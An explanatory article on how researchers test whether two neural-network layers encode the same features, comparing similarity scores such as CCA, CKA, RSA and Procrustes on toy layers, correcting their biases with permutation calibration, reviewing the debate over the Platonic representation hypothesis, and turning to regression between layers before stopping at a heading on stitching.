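# Testing whether two layers of a neural network encode the same features

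## What it means for two layers to encode the same features

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into a new list, called an activation vector. The vectors that a layer produces for a set of inputs make up its representation of those inputs. A feature is a property of the input that a layer encodes, such as the presence of fur, a curved edge or the colour red.

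Two layers, in the same network or different ones, can encode the same features even when their activations for the same image are very different. They can also arrange a set of images in nearly the same way but differ in most of their features. This matters when tracing a feature through a network's layers or applying an explanation of one model to another.

### Features as directions

"Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (one entry of the activation vector). It finds the first too loose because it includes mixtures. For example, "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like blends of the features "cat" and "car", yet the two blends together carry exactly the same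 information as the two originals. Much of the difficulty of comparing layers arises because the information in a layer does not determine how to divide it into features.

Elhage and colleagues model a feature as a direction in activation space, the space that has one axis for each neuron. If feature i is present with strength f_i and has the direction w_i, the activation vector is a sum:

x = f_1·w_1 + f_2·w_2 + f_3·w_3 + …

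The claim that networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. The directions need not line up with the neurons. In some layers the architecture makes the choice of axes arbitrary, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no particular reason for the fifth neuron of one layer to correspond to the fifth neuron of another.

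A layer can also hold more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions aren't exactly perpendicular, features interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. In one experiment, a small network had to fit five features into two dimensions. With dense features, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said they were unsure how much carries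 over to real ones.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines the same idea as y = Az. Here z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the activations of m neurons, and A is a matrix that maps z to y, with m smaller than n. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that z can still be recovered exactly from y if at most k features are active at once and A roughly preserves the distances between sparse vectors. For a random A, this requires on the order of k·ln(n/k) neurons. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, that is about 69, up to a constant factor.

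Some features may not be single directions. For example, the possible orientations of a line form a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) drops the assumption of linearity and treats a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved surface in activation space. It uses clustering to look for these manifolds.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding feature directions without labels. It is a separate, small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vectors from a code in which only a few units are active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, worked out a widely used version on language models, and Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the same design to vision models. It has an encoder,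 a decoder and a loss:

- Encoder: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec·z + b_pre
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The input x has d numbers and the code z has n, where n is usually much larger than d. Each unit of the code is called a latent. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x, computes a score for every latent, and applies the TopK rule, which keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining latent's column of W_dec by the latent's value and adds up the results. This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with latents as strengths and columns as directions. The columns form the dictionary. An older design replaces the TopK rule with a penalty on the total size of the code, but Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active.

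Self-reconstruction means encoding a layer's activations and decoding the code back into that same layer. Gao and colleagues score it by dividing its squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. One minus that ratio is R², the share of the layer's variance that the reconstruction explains.

A high R² does not guarantee that the latents are features. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could rebuild every vector perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, yet reveal no structure. Latents can also go dead, or stop activating, during training. Gao and colleagues saw this happen to up to 90% of latents when they took no countermeasures, though in their largest autoencoder only 7% were dead. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer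 Training*, add that latents may change from one training run to the next, split a feature into parts, or blend several features, so they speak only of candidate features.

Results from vision models also support that caution. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the standard quality measures for vision SAEs with an automated interpretability score, which tests how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a verbal explanation of it. The standard measures did not correlate with that score or with one another. They think a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and a sparse code may be necessary for finding interpretable features but are not sufficient.

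### Vision models and their tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each position. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. Most ViTs also add a CLS token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information about the whole image. Each layer, or block, then updates all the tokens and passes information between them. Järve and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small ViT with 12 blocks, on images of 224 × 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each image therefore has 196 patch tokens and one CLS token, each a vector of 192 numbers.

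A comparison of two transformer layers therefore has to specify which tokens it uses. Järve and colleagues use the CLS token, while Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train their autoencoders on patch tokens. The choice can change the answer. Järve and colleagues cite evidence that the CLS token captures the main object in a picture well, but captures secondary objects less well than those objects' own patch tokens do. Patch tokens can also contain information about the whole image.

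Transformers, and many convolutional networks, have residual connections, which add a block's output to its input instead of replacing it:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

Whatever block 3 writes into this running sum is still there at block 9, unless a block in between cancels it. For this reason alone, two layers of the same transformer have much in common. Järve and colleagues warn that high similarity between layers may partly reflect the residual path rather than shared meaning.

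Four kinds of pretrained model come up repeatedly in this field. A supervised ViT learns from labelled photographs to sort images into categories, commonly the 1,000 in ImageNet. CLIP learns to match each image with its accompanying text and separate it from the other texts. SigLIP also learns by contrasting images and texts. DINOv2 learns from images without labels or captions, using training objectives for both whole images and single patches.

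### Four claims behind one phrase

"These layers encode the same features" can mean that the layers carry the same information, that they arrange inputs in the same geometry, that both contain the same individual features, or that later layers use those features in the same way.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give an exact form of the claim about information. For two representations Z_1 and Z_2 of an input X, it reads

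I(X; Z_2 | Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 | Z_2) = 0

Two layers encode the same features when someone who knows Z_1 learns nothing more about the input from Z_2, and vice versa. Both directions matter because the network itself maps each layer exactly to the next, but an exact map back may not exist if the network has discarded information. The claim also depends on which maps are allowed. Two representations can differ when only rotations are allowed but match under a more flexible predictor, so "the same information" means little unless the researcher specifies the class of maps.

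A layer's geometry consists of the distances between inputs in that layer. Two layers share a geometry if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other, regardless of rotation or overall scale. Whole-layer scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure this.

Two layers encode the same individual features when each feature in one layer has its own partner in the other that is active on the same inputs, whatever its direction. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP latent that responded to Brazilian scenes, including the flag and a well-known pavement pattern, and searched DINOv2 for a counterpart. One DINOv2 latent fired on the Brazilian pictures, but it was only a partial match because the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

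Activations alone cannot establish whether a network uses a feature, because use is a matter of cause and effect. Stevens and colleagues test it by intervention. They encode an activation vector with an SAE, record the reconstruction error, change the value of one latent, decode the edited code, and add the error back. They then compare the model's output with the original output. Adding the error back ensures that only the edit can change the result. In a segmentation task, they used this method to suppress "sand" or "grass" while leaving the other elements of the scene in place.

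The table sets out what follows when two layers agree exactly in one respect.

| Exact agreement in | Same information? | Same geometry? | Same individual features? | Same use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | – | No | No | No |
| Geometry | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Individual features (all of them) | Yes, if sparse enough to decode | No | – | No |
| Use, judged by outputs | Only what the task needs | No | No | – |

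If the distances between activations are the same in two layers, up to an overall scale, the layers are rotated, mirrored or rescaled copies of each other, so any dictionary of features for one converts directly into an equally good dictionary for the other. Real layers never agree exactly, and near agreement guarantees much less, because a few features with large activations can determine most of the distances.

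Conversely, two layers can encode the same features and still have different geometry. Liu and colleagues showed this for layers in superposition, where the usual linear scores depend on the matrix A as well as on the features. In their simulations, heavily compressed pairs with identical features sometimes scored lower than lightly compressed pairs that shared only some features. They do not call the scores flawed, since the scores compare activations rather than features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) supports the point with trained SAEs. Replacing neurons with SAE latents typically raised alignment in toy models, and it also raised regression scores between vision networks.

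Two layers can share information without sharing features. Suppose one layer has a direction for "red" and another for "square", with blue and circle as the only alternatives. A second layer has four directions, one each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. Each layer can be computed from the other, but a sparse dictionary would list two features for the first and four for the second. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cross-reconstruction (encoding one layer and decoding the code into the other) from one-to-one agreement between the features. It reports that training for either one did not reliably produce the other.

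Almudévar and Ortega prove that two layers with the same information about the input support equally good predictions on every task that is a function of the input. The proof assumes ideal predictors, so it describes what later layers could do. The actual later layers have fixed weights and may ignore a feature in one network that they rely on in another. Equal behaviour also doesn't show that two layers encode the same features, because two classifiers can agree on every label even when only one of them has discarded the background. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) cites recurrent networks that performed one task with similar dynamics and different geometry. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), concludes that functional and representational measures cannot in general be expected to correlate. According to the survey,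 however, if the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

### Toy layers with known features

In trained networks nobody has a list of the true features, so it helps to have a few artificial layers for which the right answer is known. Take five sources, s1 to s5. They are independent of one another, each has a variance of one, and each is sparse, so that it is zero for most inputs. Every source counts as one feature. Five toy layers, with three neurons each, combine them as follows:

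- A = (s1, s2, s3)
- B = A rotated
- C = (s1, s2, s4)
- A* = (10·s1, s2, s3)
- C* = (10·s1, s4, s5)

A and B differ only in their axes. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two neurons gives B = ((s1 − s2)/√2, (s1 + s2)/√2, s3), so two of its neurons are now blends like cat minus car. A good test should show that both layers have the same information, the same geometry and the same three features. Sparsity makes it possible to find the features. If two sources are seldom active together, most of the non-zero points in B lie along three lines, which are the directions of s1, s2 and s3. If the sources were Gaussian, the points would form a round cloud and no direction would stand out.

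A and C partially overlap. A good test should identify s1 and s2 as shared, s3 as present only in A, and s4 as present only in C. A single intermediate score would be accurate but would not identify which features matched.

A* and C* each encode three features but share only one, s1. Because s1 has a variance of 100 and each of the other features has a variance of 1, s1 largely determines the distances between inputs in both layers. A test of features should still return s1 as the only match, and list s2 and s3 as unique to A* and s4 and s5 as unique to C*. A test of geometry or explained variance may correctly find the two layers very similar, but its result should not be read as a count of shared features.

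The toy layers are simpler than real ones in two ways. They have as many neurons as sources, so there is no superposition. There are also no layers after them, so we cannot use them to test whether two networks use a feature in the same way.

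## Similarity scores for whole layers

The simplest way to compare two layers is to compute a single similarity score. A researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and stacks each layer's activation vectors into a matrix. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per neuron, so X is n × p_1 and Y is n × p_2. The researcher then centres each matrix by subtracting every column's mean, so that a constant offset in the activations doesn't affect the score.

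Similarity scores differ mainly in which changes to a layer's activations leave the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) sorts them by three such changes. An invertible linear map can stretch, shear and mix the neurons in any way that another linear map can undo. An orthogonal map only rotates or reflects the space. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. A score that ignores all invertible linear maps suits someone who thinks that stretching one direction tenfold changes nothing important, while someone who cares about the distances between inputs will want a score that ignores only rotation, reflection and overall scale.

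### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for directions along which the two layers vary together. It picks one weighted sum of the neurons in X and one weighted sum of the neurons in Y so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is ρ_1. It then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ_2, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. A common summary is the mean squared correlation, with p_1 as the width of the narrower layer:

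R²_CCA = (ρ_1² + ρ_2² + … + ρ_p1²) / p_1

Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change this number, because different weights in the sums can compensate for the map. A good argument for this property is that the next layer's weights can undo the map, as they can a rotation, so the network's output stays the same.

Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless argue against using scores that are unchanged by invertible linear maps, and they prove that such scores fail completely for wide layers. Suppose two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and each layer's activation vectors are linearly independent. An invertible linear map then turns one layer's activations into the other's, so any score unchanged by such maps rates the layers as identical. Layers this wide aren't rare. A convolutional layer with 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid produces 100,352 activations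 per image, about twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

They also point out that training is sensitive to scale. Gradient descent learns fastest along a layer's large principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and networks trained from different random weights develop similar large components. CCA discards the information about which components are large.

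Two variants of CCA are designed to partly account for how much of a layer's activity each direction explains. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the largest principal components, just enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 99%, and runs CCA on those. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean of the correlations with a weighted one. The weight of the i-th correlation is α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, x_j⟩|, where h_i is the i-th weighted sum and x_j is the column of the j-th neuron. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity therefore get more weight.

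### Centered kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs, so it needs no matching of neurons. For each layer, it takes the dot product of every pair of activation vectors. This gives two tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, which both have n rows and n columns however wide the layers are. After centring, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long list of numbers, a description that *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also gives. With plain dot products, the same quantity has a second form:

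CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Up to a constant that cancels, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other. The denominator does the same within each layer, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Linear CKA doesn't change when a layer's activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, but it does change when they are stretched along one direction.

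Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another similarity measure, usually the radial basis function exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, so a small σ makes the score depend mostly on near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs and found that kernel and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments.

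Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Within each layer, it computes a distance for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs and ranks those distances. It then correlates the two layers' rankings. With Euclidean distances, RSA is invariant to the same changes as linear CKA. Some researchers instead use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, which a rotation can change because it depends on each vector's mean over neurons.

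### Procrustes distance and mutual nearest neighbours

The Procrustes distance comes from physically laying one cloud of points over the other. It is the smallest remaining gap after the best rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

A singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the best Q directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns the distance d into a score, 1 − d/‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can fall below zero. This score depends on the overall scale of the layers unless the researcher normalises them first.

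For each input, mutual k-nearest neighbours lists the k closest other inputs in each layer and counts how many appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share seven inputs, that input scores 0.7. The score for the two layers is the average over all inputs. Distorting a layer doesn't change the score as long as the lists stay the same, even if every distance changes.

### The scores on the toy layers

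In the toy layers, A and B hold the same three features on different axes, while A and C share two of their three features. A* and C* share only s1, which is ten times as strong as the other features in those layers. With unlimited inputs, the scores are as follows.

| Score | Changes it ignores | A and B | A and C | A* and C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
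| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | The same, if the kept subspace doesn't change | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | Overall scale | 1 | about 0.7 | about 0.8 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9998 |
| Procrustes score | Rotation, reflection | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

In the last column (A* and C*), the shared source s1 has a variance of 100 in each layer, so its covariance across the layers is also 100. No other pair of neurons covaries, so the numerator of CKA is 100² = 10,000. Each factor in the denominator is √(100² + 1² + 1²), and their product is 10,002. The CKA score is therefore 10,000/10,002, or about 0.9998. The CCA correlations are 1, 0 and 0, and their mean square is 1/3.

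Kornblith and colleagues give the general reason. Let λ_i be the variance of a layer's i-th principal component and u_i its normalised pattern of activity over the inputs. Then

R²_CCA = Σ_i Σ_j ⟨u_i^X, u_j^Y⟩² / p_1

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i^X · λ_j^Y · ⟨u_i^X, u_j^Y⟩² / (√Σ_i (λ_i^X)² · √Σ_j (λ_j^Y)²)

So linear CKA is CCA with each match weighted by the product of its variances in the two layers. A feature that is ten times as strong has a hundred times the variance and, if both layers contain it at that strength, ten thousand times the weight. SVCCA falls between CCA and linear CKA, and its score depends on the variance cut-off. At 99% it keeps two components of each toy layer and returns 0.50, while at 98% it keeps only s1 and returns 1.

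The same weighting can also make CKA low when two layers encode the same features. A and A* contain the same three features, but linear CKA between them is only 0.59 because one neuron's activations are ten times larger in A*. The next layer could cancel this by dividing that neuron's column of weights by ten, so rescaling a neuron can change the score substantially without changing the function the network computes.

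RSA and nearest-neighbour scores depend on how sparse the sources are. Suppose each source is active on one input in ten. Then s1 is zero for both inputs in 81% of pairs, and the distances in those pairs depend on unrelated features in A* and C*. The rank correlation is about 0.55, far below CKA, because RSA weights every pair equally, however large its distance. The nearest-neighbour score is lower still, because for nine inputs in ten the neighbours depend on s2 and s3 in A* and on s4 and s5 in C*.

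CCA gets 1/3 here because every feature has its own dimension and there are plenty of inputs, but it does not count shared features in general. In a layer with more features than neurons, the number of matching dimensions does not equal the number of matching features. Whole-layer scores also don't identify which features are shared, as Dhimoila and colleagues note. A CCA score of 1/3 could come from one matching feature or from three partial matches.

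### Tests with a known answer

Researchers have mostly tested these scores on problems whose answers they thought they knew. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they used the scores to find the most similar layer in another. They reasoned that a good score should be highest for the layer at the same depth.

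Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 10.6% for mean squared CCA. With about ten layers to choose from, the last two were little better than chance. Kernel CKA matched linear CKA at most bandwidths but dropped to 80.6% at the smallest.

This result helped make CKA a standard tool, but the gap was specific to the architecture. When the same researchers tried Transformer encoders, whose layers all have the same width, every score did much better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best. That fits their theorem about wide layers, though it doesn't prove that width caused the failures. The test also measures only whether a score can be used to recognise a layer, and a few dominant directions could be enough for that. Kornblith and colleagues found that in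 the 64-unit layer just before the classifier, the part shared by two networks had about 10 dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) checks similarity scores against network behaviour. A score should be specific, placing two networks close together if they differ only in their random seed, and sensitive, placing a layer far from a copy of itself that has lost enough important principal components to hurt accuracy. PWCCA failed on specificity and CKA failed on sensitivity. The toy layers show how CKA can be insensitive, since deleting s2 and s3 from A* destroys two of its three features, but CKA between the original and the damaged copy is still 0.9999.

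*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) ran a later version of the sensitivity test that cut the rank of a layer's activations step by step, and reported rank correlations for each score. In one block of a ResNet-18 (a small convolutional network with residual connections) on CIFAR-10, Kendall's τ was 0.84 for PWCCA, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.51 for the Procrustes distance. Results from one block of one network don't establish a general ranking, but PWCCA did well here on sensitivity, which Ding and colleagues had not faulted it for.

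The *ReSi* benchmark of Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) uses two separate sources of ground truth. Some tests use the models' predictions. For example, one test checks across many pairs of models whether pairs with more similar representations also have smaller differences in accuracy. Other tests don't use outputs and instead take the right answer from how the researchers constructed the models. The distinction is useful because a score that does badly on the accuracy test may still measure something real that accuracy doesn't reflect.

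### Bias from few inputs and many dimensions

Several of these scores can be well above zero for unrelated layers when there are few inputs compared with neurons. Some neurons will then covary by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of these chance covariances. This is a problem for all of these tests, because they rely on unrelated layers scoring near zero.

Gröger and colleagues work out the size of the effect for independent noise with the same variance in every direction. The expected sum of squared covariances between layers of width d_x and d_y is

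d_x · d_y / (n − 1)

For two unrelated noise layers of equal width d, dividing by the within-layer terms gives a CKA of roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs. Two such layers, each 768 neurons wide, would score about 0.43 on 1,000 inputs. Real layers have most of their variance in fewer directions, so their chance score is usually lower, but it still grows with width. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of vision transformers on a fixed set of 1,024 images and found that the chance score rose with the combined width of the two layers, with a correlation of 0.88.

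Measured CKA is also biased when two layers share a genuine but partial signal. It provably climbs towards 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues reported that wider networks had more similar representations, with CKA approaching 1. A bias of this kind would push CKA in the same direction, which affects how to read older results like this one.

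Procrustes scores inflate with width much as CKA does. Mean CCA is least reliable when the width is close to the number of inputs. RSA stays near zero for unrelated noise. The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01.

Searching for the best match introduces a separate bias. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, so this bias makes them look more alike.

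### Calibration against a permutation null

Gröger and colleagues propose a remedy that works with any of the scores. It estimates what the score would be if the two layers were unrelated, then measures how far the actual score exceeds that estimate.

1. Compute the score s for the real data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each activation vector in X now has the wrong partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this about 200 times.
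3. Pool the real and shuffled scores, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27, and a perfect score stays at 1. If the researcher picked the best of many layer pairs, each shuffled run must apply one shuffle to all the layers of the second model, score every pair and keep the maximum. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure for every score it reports.

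The calibrated scores stayed at zero on several kinds of synthetic noise, while the raw scores drifted upwards. The false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. The results for CKA closely matched a correction that other researchers had derived algebraically.

Shuffling is only valid if the inputs are interchangeable. Patch tokens are not interchangeable because those from the same image resemble each other, so a comparison of patch tokens should shuffle whole images. The null is also easy to reject, since two vision models that both separate dogs from buildings will do so even if they share little else. Rejecting it rules out chance but gives little information about how much the layers have in common. To judge that, a researcher also needs an upper reference point, such as the score of two models that ought to be very similar.

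### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These biases became a matter of debate because of a broad hypothesis that Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks are converging on a single representation of reality as they grow and train on more data, whether the data are images, text or something else. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) traces the name, the Platonic representation hypothesis, to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall and mistake them for reality. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same things.

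For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then measured agreement with mutual nearest neighbours at k = 10. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. The trend was weaker when measured with CKA.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with calibration on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its linear CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes scores, and from 0.65 to about zero for a version of CKA with a built-in bias correction. It barely changed for mutual nearest neighbours, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but calibration removed most of the evidence that the overall geometry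 becomes more alike as models improve.

They then used kernel CKA with a small bandwidth to check whether the models agree on the distances to these neighbours, and found no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which points are neighbours but not on how far apart those points are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even that. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 images is about 1% of the collection, and in a set that sparse, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. Two models can agree on that neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries and added more candidates. With 15 million candidates, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k =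 1. When they kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, agreement held steady.

The larger collection size alone doesn't seem to explain the falling score, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail. They think the local agreement that survived calibration in Gröger's study reflects the same coarse overlap, since that study also used 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

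Their follow-up on ImageNet is a real example of the problem with A* and C*. They gave language models long written descriptions of the images and compared the resulting representations with DINOv2's. Agreement was 83–92% of the level found between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. They then rebuilt both representations from their principal components, adding one at a time from the largest down. RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 once all were included, while CKA barely changed. Those three components held around 30% of the variance in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA. Each model ordered the inputs consistently by its smaller components, so these weren't noise, but the two models' orders differed.

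Supporters of the original hypothesis can fairly reply that it predicts where models are heading, so weak agreement today doesn't refute it. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that Huh and colleagues had expected agreement to be limited when images and captions carry different information. In Koepke and colleagues' own test, recent language models did not follow the old trend line on reasoning benchmarks with any of the four sizes of DINOv2, but the study did not scale the language and vision models together. On two of the measures of language ability closest to the original ones, the trend partly continued when agreement was measured by nearest neighbours, but not when it was measured by calibrated CKA or RSA. Gröger and colleagues say that their finding "refines rather than refutes" the hypothesis. Matching geometry would imply matching neighbours, so the stronger claim would also predict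 the evidence they found.

That last reply is correct but gives the stronger claim little support, since matching neighbours would also appear if that claim were false and the models had merely learned the same categories. Current evidence supports a shared coarse layout between vision and language models, but not a shared representation in the sense that Huh and colleagues meant.

The evidence of similarity is much stronger between vision models. Koepke and colleagues found RSA of about 0.95 between models of one family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, and adding the small components lowered the agreement by only 0.02. The scores still depend heavily on the choice of test images. Nearest-neighbour agreement between pairs of vision models ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 with one image per ImageNet class and from 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty. The scores rose because, with twenty images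 per class, an image's ten nearest neighbours could all come from its own class in every model.

The single-author preprint *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) defends a narrower form of convergence, limited to one type of data at a time. Radwan took the 16 largest directions of variation across a panel of vision models and reports that a shared part survives Gröger's calibration, both for CKA and for nearest neighbours. The shared part is small, with an effective dimension of about 3.5, and it doesn't extend equally to all vision models. The calibrated scores clearly separated two groups of models, 12 trained to tell images apart and 2 trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, so the training objective still makes a large difference to what two vision models have in common.

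## Predicting one layer from another, and joining networks by stitching

A similarity score compares two layers without showing how to get from one to the other. A more direct approach is to fit a map from one layer's activations to the other's and test it on new images. Regression measures how close the predicted activations are to the real ones. In stitching, the predicted activations are fed into the rest of the second network to see whether it can still perform its task.

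### Linear regression between layers

Let X and Y be the centred activation matrices of layers A and B, with one row per input. A linear map M predicts layer B as Ŷ = XM. Ridge regression chooses the M that minimises

‖Y − XM‖² + λ‖M‖²

which gives M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. The term with λ penalises large weights, so the map relies less on chance patterns in the data. The usual score is R², applied here to the prediction of another layer instead of to a self-reconstruction:

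R² = 1 − ‖Y − Ŷ‖² / ‖Y − Ȳ‖²

Here every row of Ȳ is layer B's mean activation vector, so a prediction that does worse than the mean scores below 0.

The researcher has to compute R² on held-out images, which were not used to fit M or choose λ. Unpenalized regression on p neurons of pure noise explains, on average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of the variance across the n images used for fitting. With 768 neurons and 1,024 images, the average R² is 0.75 even if the two layers are unrelated. On held-out images, the same map would have an R² below zero.

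Ridge regression can also miss a good map. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tried to predict how a hand-designed image descriptor changes when the image is rotated. Their map had about a million weights, and they fitted it on 1,000 images. Plain least squares overfitted badly and ridge regression did better, but the best method was a sparse regression that allowed five non-zero weights per output. For a 180-degree rotation, reordering the descriptor's entries gives a perfect prediction, and the sparse regression found this solution while ridge regression didn't.

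Like CKA, R² gives more weight to features with large activations. In the toy layers A* = (10·s1, s2, s3) and C* = (10·s1, s4, s5), regression predicts the first neuron of C* perfectly and the other two not at all. The R² is 100/102, or 0.98, although the layers share only one of three features. Averaging the R² of the individual neurons gives 0.33, but rotating C* changes that average.

### Direction and the strength of the map

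Unlike CKA, R² depends on which layer is the input. A layer that contains only s1 and s2 can be predicted perfectly from A = (s1, s2, s3), but predicting A from that layer gives an R² of 0.67, because the smaller layer has no information about s3.

In a feed-forward network, each layer is a fixed function of the one before it. The full set of token vectors at block 3 of a vision transformer therefore determines the set at block 9, and a map that copied the blocks in between would predict block 9 with an R² of exactly 1, whatever features the two blocks encode. A single token's vector at block 3 does not determine the same token's vector at block 9, because the blocks in between mix in information from other tokens. Block 9 is not guaranteed to determine block 3.

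Strong maps cause the same problem between different networks. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if a layer is invertible, meaning that its activations are enough to reconstruct the image, then a map from it to any layer of any other network must exist, because the map could reconstruct the image and run the other network on it. The existence of a map is therefore little evidence that the two layers encode the same features, and the researcher has to ask whether a simple map is enough. "Simple" usually means linear, sometimes further restricted to rotations, low-rank maps or maps with few non-zero weights.

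Restricting the map also creates an asymmetry. In the earlier example, one layer has a direction for "red" and one for "square", and the next layer has a direction for each of the four combinations of colour and shape. A linear map predicts the first layer perfectly from the second, because "red" is the sum of "red square" and "red circle". In the other direction, if half the images are red and half are square, independently, linear R² is only 0.67, because "red square" requires both properties at once and a weighted sum can't express that. A single non-linear step, max(0, red + square − 1), computes "red square" exactly.

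So an earlier layer can contain the information in a later one even when the linear R² from the earlier layer to the later one is low. Two layers can also divide their information into different features when the R² is 1, as it is here for predicting the earlier layer from the later one.

### How stitching works

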